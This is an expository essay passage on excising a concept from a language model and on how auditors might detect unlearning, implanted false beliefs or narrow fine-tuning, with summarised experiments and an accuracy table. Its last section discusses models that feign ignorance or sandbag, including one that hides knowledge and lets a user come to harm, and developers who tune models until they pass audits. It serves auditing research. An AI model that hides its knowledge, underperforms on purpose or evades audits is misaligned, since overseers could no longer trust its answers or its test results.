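Slocum and colleagues' experiments on pretending are a rough test of whether a model can keep to a premise it knows is false. They told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It was also less likely to keep pretending when a wrong answer would cause real harm. A vault model would have to keep reasoning as if its imaginary camera existed, even when its answer had serious consequences.

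Their training experiments suggest another difficulty. A warning at the top of each document that its contents were false barely weakened the implanted beliefs, except for the most absurd facts. But when they trained the model on conversations in which it had been told to pretend, the belief disappeared once they removed the instruction. They suspect that this training changed something like the model's ability to play a role rather than its ordinary beliefs.

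If that is right, a habit the AI learns on real microphones might not carry over to questions it recognises as hypothetical. The owner could try to avoid this by presenting the microphone exercises as thought experiments too, so that the AI practises on the same kind of question it will later have to answer. The AI might still notice the real microphone on the wall and ignore the hypothetical framing.

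A model can also learn to accept premises in general. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat any text between two markers in its prompt as true. They wrote about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, with a few hundred documents for most of them, and put the relevant fact in front of each document during training. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts it had never seen.

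On simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact, without noting that it came from the prompt, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words partway through its processing. When the original model processed a false fact from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translation. In the trained model, these words appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones.

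This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to take a premise seriously regardless of its content. It also suggests that variety matters, and removing one sensor provides very little. A developer might have to remove dozens of kinds of sensor, and each removal has its own drawbacks. The trained model also did worse under pushback from a user than one trained on a single fact, and obvious falsehoods were among its weak points.

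The comparison makes the vault scheme look better than it is in one respect. Sutradhar and Roger could include absurd facts in the training because they only needed a language model to write documents about those facts. If an owner made up readings for an invisible camera, the AI would again learn what people make up, which is the problem that removing a real sensor was meant to solve.

### Questions around the gap

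An outside auditor has an easier task than the vault's owner, because the auditor only has to find what is missing. An auditor who suspects that knowledge of microphones was removed can ask about things that depend on them, such as what evidence the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over, or what a radio announcer speaks into. An excised model might correctly give the year Nixon resigned and the names of the people involved, but no sensible account of the tapes. If it invents explanations for both the tapes and the radio, they will probably be inconsistent with each other.

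One bad answer is weak evidence of deliberate removal, since every model has weak spots. The evidence is stronger if the model can answer questions about comparable things. If it can explain cameras, thermometers and telescopes in detail but can't say what a microphone is, ordinary ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

Finding a hole without knowing where to look is harder. Ko and colleagues searched unlearned models for harmless knowledge they had lost. They counted a question as a knowledge hole if it was well formed, the original model answered it well, the unlearned model answered it badly, and the removed texts did not contain the answer. An outsider usually doesn't have the original model, so they would have to use another of similar ability and would mistake some ordinary weaknesses for holes. They would also drop the last condition, because it excludes questions about the removed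 subject itself.

Ko and colleagues' automated search could still help because it doesn't require knowing what the developer removed. It learns from the treated model's bad answers which questions to try next. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* takes patterns from the removed answers, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", and applies them to harmless topics. For example, a model that had unlearned how to make weapons might be unusually bad at recipes. This test requires the removed texts, so it is more useful to developers checking their own work than to outsiders.

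If the auditor can see the probabilities that a model gives to words, they can search more broadly using surprise scores such as bits per byte. They can score thousands of passages on different subjects and look for subjects where the model's scores differ unusually from another model's. Average scores can miss a few leaked facts, as Luo and colleagues warn about vintage models. A high score for microphones would therefore show that the model had read little about them, but it might still know a few facts.

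### Traces left by unlearning

Unlearning changes a model that already works, and the change can be detectable. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell unlearned models from their originals. They removed knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity from four models and collected answers to questions about those subjects and about general knowledge. They then tested the classifier on answers to new questions. The table gives its accuracy for three of the models after RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the removed subject. Guessing would score 50%.

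| Model | Parameters (billions) | Removed subjects | General knowledge | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| Yi | 34 | 94% | 96% | 87% |

Unlearning is easy to detect from answers about the removed subjects, because RMU makes a model write near-gibberish about them. It is more surprising that the classifier could also identify the largest model from its answers to unrelated questions. It identified the smallest, Zephyr with 7 billion parameters, from general knowledge answers only 54% of the time. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but if larger models are easier to detect, unlearning in a leading model would be hard to hide.

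The classifier was almost always right, even for Zephyr, when it had access to the model's activity just before its output. Another unlearning method, which trains the model to rate the removed texts as bad answers, was even easier to detect. The classifier detected it in Zephyr at least 99% of the time from the text alone, because the method had made Zephyr's answers worse on every subject.

The classifier must be trained on examples of unlearned and original models, which an outsider may not have for the model in question. It sometimes works on a model it wasn't trained on. A classifier trained on Zephyr's activity recognised the unlearned Yi model with 99% accuracy, but one trained on Llama's scored between 49% and 58% on the other three models, which is close to guessing.

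After finding that a model has unlearned something, an auditor would want to know what. Chen and colleagues measured how certain the model was about each next word. Unlearning changes this certainty far more on the removed subjects than on others, so they could tell with more than 70% accuracy whether a question concerned a removed subject. An auditor could run the same check across many topics and see where the unusual answers cluster. An attacker could do the same to learn which models to retrain and on what.

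None of this applies directly to a model trained on filtered data. No earlier version of the model had the knowledge, so an auditor has no change to detect and must find what is missing.

### Traces left by narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject can leave a trace that reveals the subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured the average difference in activations between models before and after such training, using the first five tokens of unrelated web pages. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into the word "culinary". Adding an exaggerated version of the difference to the model made it write about baking when asked for a joke.

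The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and let it ask each model five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 30 of the 33 models, or 91%. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with its raw pretrained version, so an auditor might not need the exact model that the developer started from.

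All 33 models had gained something, such as a false belief, a fondness for cats or a secret word. Unlearning also trains a model on a narrow set of texts, so it might leave a similar trace, but these results don't establish that. Developers can weaken the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. Most unlearning methods already train on a retain set, which may have a similar effect.

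A developer who replaces the removed knowledge with falsehoods also risks the model revealing them. Slocum and colleagues found that models often revealed an implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The synthetic training documents used many more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the models had apparently learned to associate the fact with surprise. Labelling the documents with a marker and mixing in web pages made models much less likely to identify their implanted facts. Removing knowledge without replacing it avoids this risk because it implants no false belief.

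### Ignorant or pretending?

A model that answers as if it had never heard of microphones might be hiding what it knows, because developers trained it to or because it has goals of its own. If it simply avoids the right answers, it will score far below chance on a multiple-choice test. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing should get about 50 right, give or take about 6, so a score of 20 would reveal that it was avoiding answers it knew. The test would not catch a model that deliberately got about 50 right.

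Slocum and colleagues' results on pretending suggest putting the model under pressure. An auditor could describe a user who is about to read out a bank password beside a small device with a thin disc behind a grille. A model that is only pretending not to recognize the device may stop pretending in order to warn the user, while a model that lacks the knowledge would see no reason for a warning. This should work fairly well on a model whose developers merely taught it to feign ignorance, but a misaligned model determined to hide its knowledge could let the user go ahead.

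The auditor can also look for the knowledge directly by checking whether ideas of recording or eavesdropping appear in the model's internal activity when it reads the description. This is more convincing than what the model says, but a developer can make it less reliable. Sutradhar and Roger trained their model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact in its prompt without mentioning where the fact came from. The model then did better on several tests of belief, but they trusted those tests less because they had trained it on nearly the same thing the tests measured.

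If a developer keeps adjusting an excised model until it passes every audit, the audits can no longer show whether the knowledge is gone. The adjustments might have removed what remained of it, or they might have taught the model to keep it in a form the audits don't detect. Relearning tests are harder to spoil this way, and an auditor can also keep some questions secret from the developer.
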